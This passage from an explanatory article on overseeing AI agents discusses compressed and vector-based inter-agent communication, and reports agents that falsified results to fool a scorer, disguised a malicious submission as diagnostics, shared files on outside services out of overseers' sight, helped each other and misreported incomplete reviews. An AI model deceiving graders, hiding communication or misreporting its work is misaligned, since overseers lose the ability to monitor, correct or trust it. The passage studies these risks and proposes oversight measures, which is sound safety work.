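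Most of the raw entries were fragments of files, often compressed. METR identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer. The agents had scripts for sending and receiving these files, but the investigators first had to work out how the fragments fitted together.

Compact messages can make communication much more efficient. In the maintenance experiment described earlier, agents using G2CP's fixed commands exchanged 73% fewer tokens than agents writing free text. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, compressing the manual raised the number of correct answers from 74 to 100 without a longer message. Neither code has to be much harder for overseers to understand, because designers wrote both and can give people the means to translate them. When agents invent their own shorthand, overseers have no ready-made translation.

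Agents could save more by communicating without words. Internally, a language model represents information as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It normally uses them to choose one token at a time, but a designer can instead pass them directly to another model. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. The vector's figure is an upper limit, since the receiving model may be able to use little of that information.

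A person can't read such a vector, so an overseer would need another program to translate it into words and could not easily tell whether the translation had left something out. When an exchange between agents matters to safety, even a large saving in computing doesn't seem worth losing messages that people can read. Written reasoning could become hard to read too. Mowshowitz was very concerned about what GPT-6 Astra's model card, OpenAI's description of the model, implied for people's ability to monitor it.

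### What if agents write for the overseer?

An agent that expects a person to read its messages may word them to look innocent. For example, the agent behind the malicious submission to Hugging Face described it in the title and text as a draft for diagnostics, presumably in case someone there looked at it.

METR searched its transcripts for agents trying to deceive humans and found only rare and fairly weak cases. This is limited reassurance, because the agents were mainly worried about the scorer. They expected it to read their transcripts and put great effort into making them misleading. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified results. Those METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. If the agents had cared as much about a human reader, they might have put the same effort into deceiving that person.

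The agents don't seem to have disguised their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the agents might not have disguised their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it. If so, a developer who rewarded reasoning for looking innocent could destroy its value as evidence, because the model would learn to write it for a reader.

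Disguised messages can still be useful to an overseer who has other records. The submission's bland title became evidence of deception once investigators could compare it with what the code did. Agents that want to work together must also tell each other enough to act on, which limits how much they can hide unless they share a code the overseer can't read. Reasoning can mislead without any disguise, and Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which models' explanations left out what had led to their answers. An overseer should therefore trust a text more when it fits what the agent did and what the agent wrote for other readers.

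### Commitments, message types and a duty to report

One proposal is for agents to make public commitments that others can check. Before a review, for example, an agent could commit to opening all 40 files, and a program could later check its tool calls to see whether it did. Smyth and colleagues cite an existing test of this kind, SPADE-Bench (Bu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far an agent's actions depart from its declared plan. Such commitments, like Singh's social commitments, can be checked without knowing what the agent intended.

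Checking an agent's commitment against a log of its actions reveals only what the commitment covers and the log records. For example, the log may record that an agent opened a file but not that it ignored most of the contents. An agent may also promise very little, so the user or developer should set the terms of the commitment. The agent must not be able to alter the log, or it could appear to keep any promise.

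Fixed message types would make it easier to search through many messages. If every message on the July board had had standard fields for sender, receiver and type, METR would not have had to guess them from dozens of improvised labels. With such fields, an overseer could quickly see which agents were giving orders and which were following them, and read their exchanges first.

However, a message's type does not show that the message is accurate. METR counted 351 messages that looked like automatic alerts from the scorer's activity, but expects most were false positives. An alert that an agent set off by accident looked the same as a real one. Agents can also avoid using the types by communicating elsewhere, as some did in July by sharing files on outside services.

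The most ambitious proposal is to require agents to report problems to a person. Their reports could reveal problems that an overseer wouldn't know to look for, while there was still time to act. The requirement would also address two of the reasons METR found for agents' silence, if the instructions made reporting part of the task and gave agents somewhere to send reports. The instructions should also make clear that telling other agents is not enough, because some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead of telling a person. Mowshowitz passes on a related suggestion, that developers give agents an open place to communicate with people and with each other, and thinks it may be wise.

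Telling agents to report problems is not enough by itself. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain the scope of their reviews, most agents whose reviews were incomplete still gave misleading accounts. Agents might be more candid about others' misconduct than about their own shortcomings, but the fact that agents helped each other in July is some reason to doubt this. A developer could test how often agents report others' misconduct by planting a known violation, such as a message in which one agent offers another a stolen password, and counting how many agents report it.
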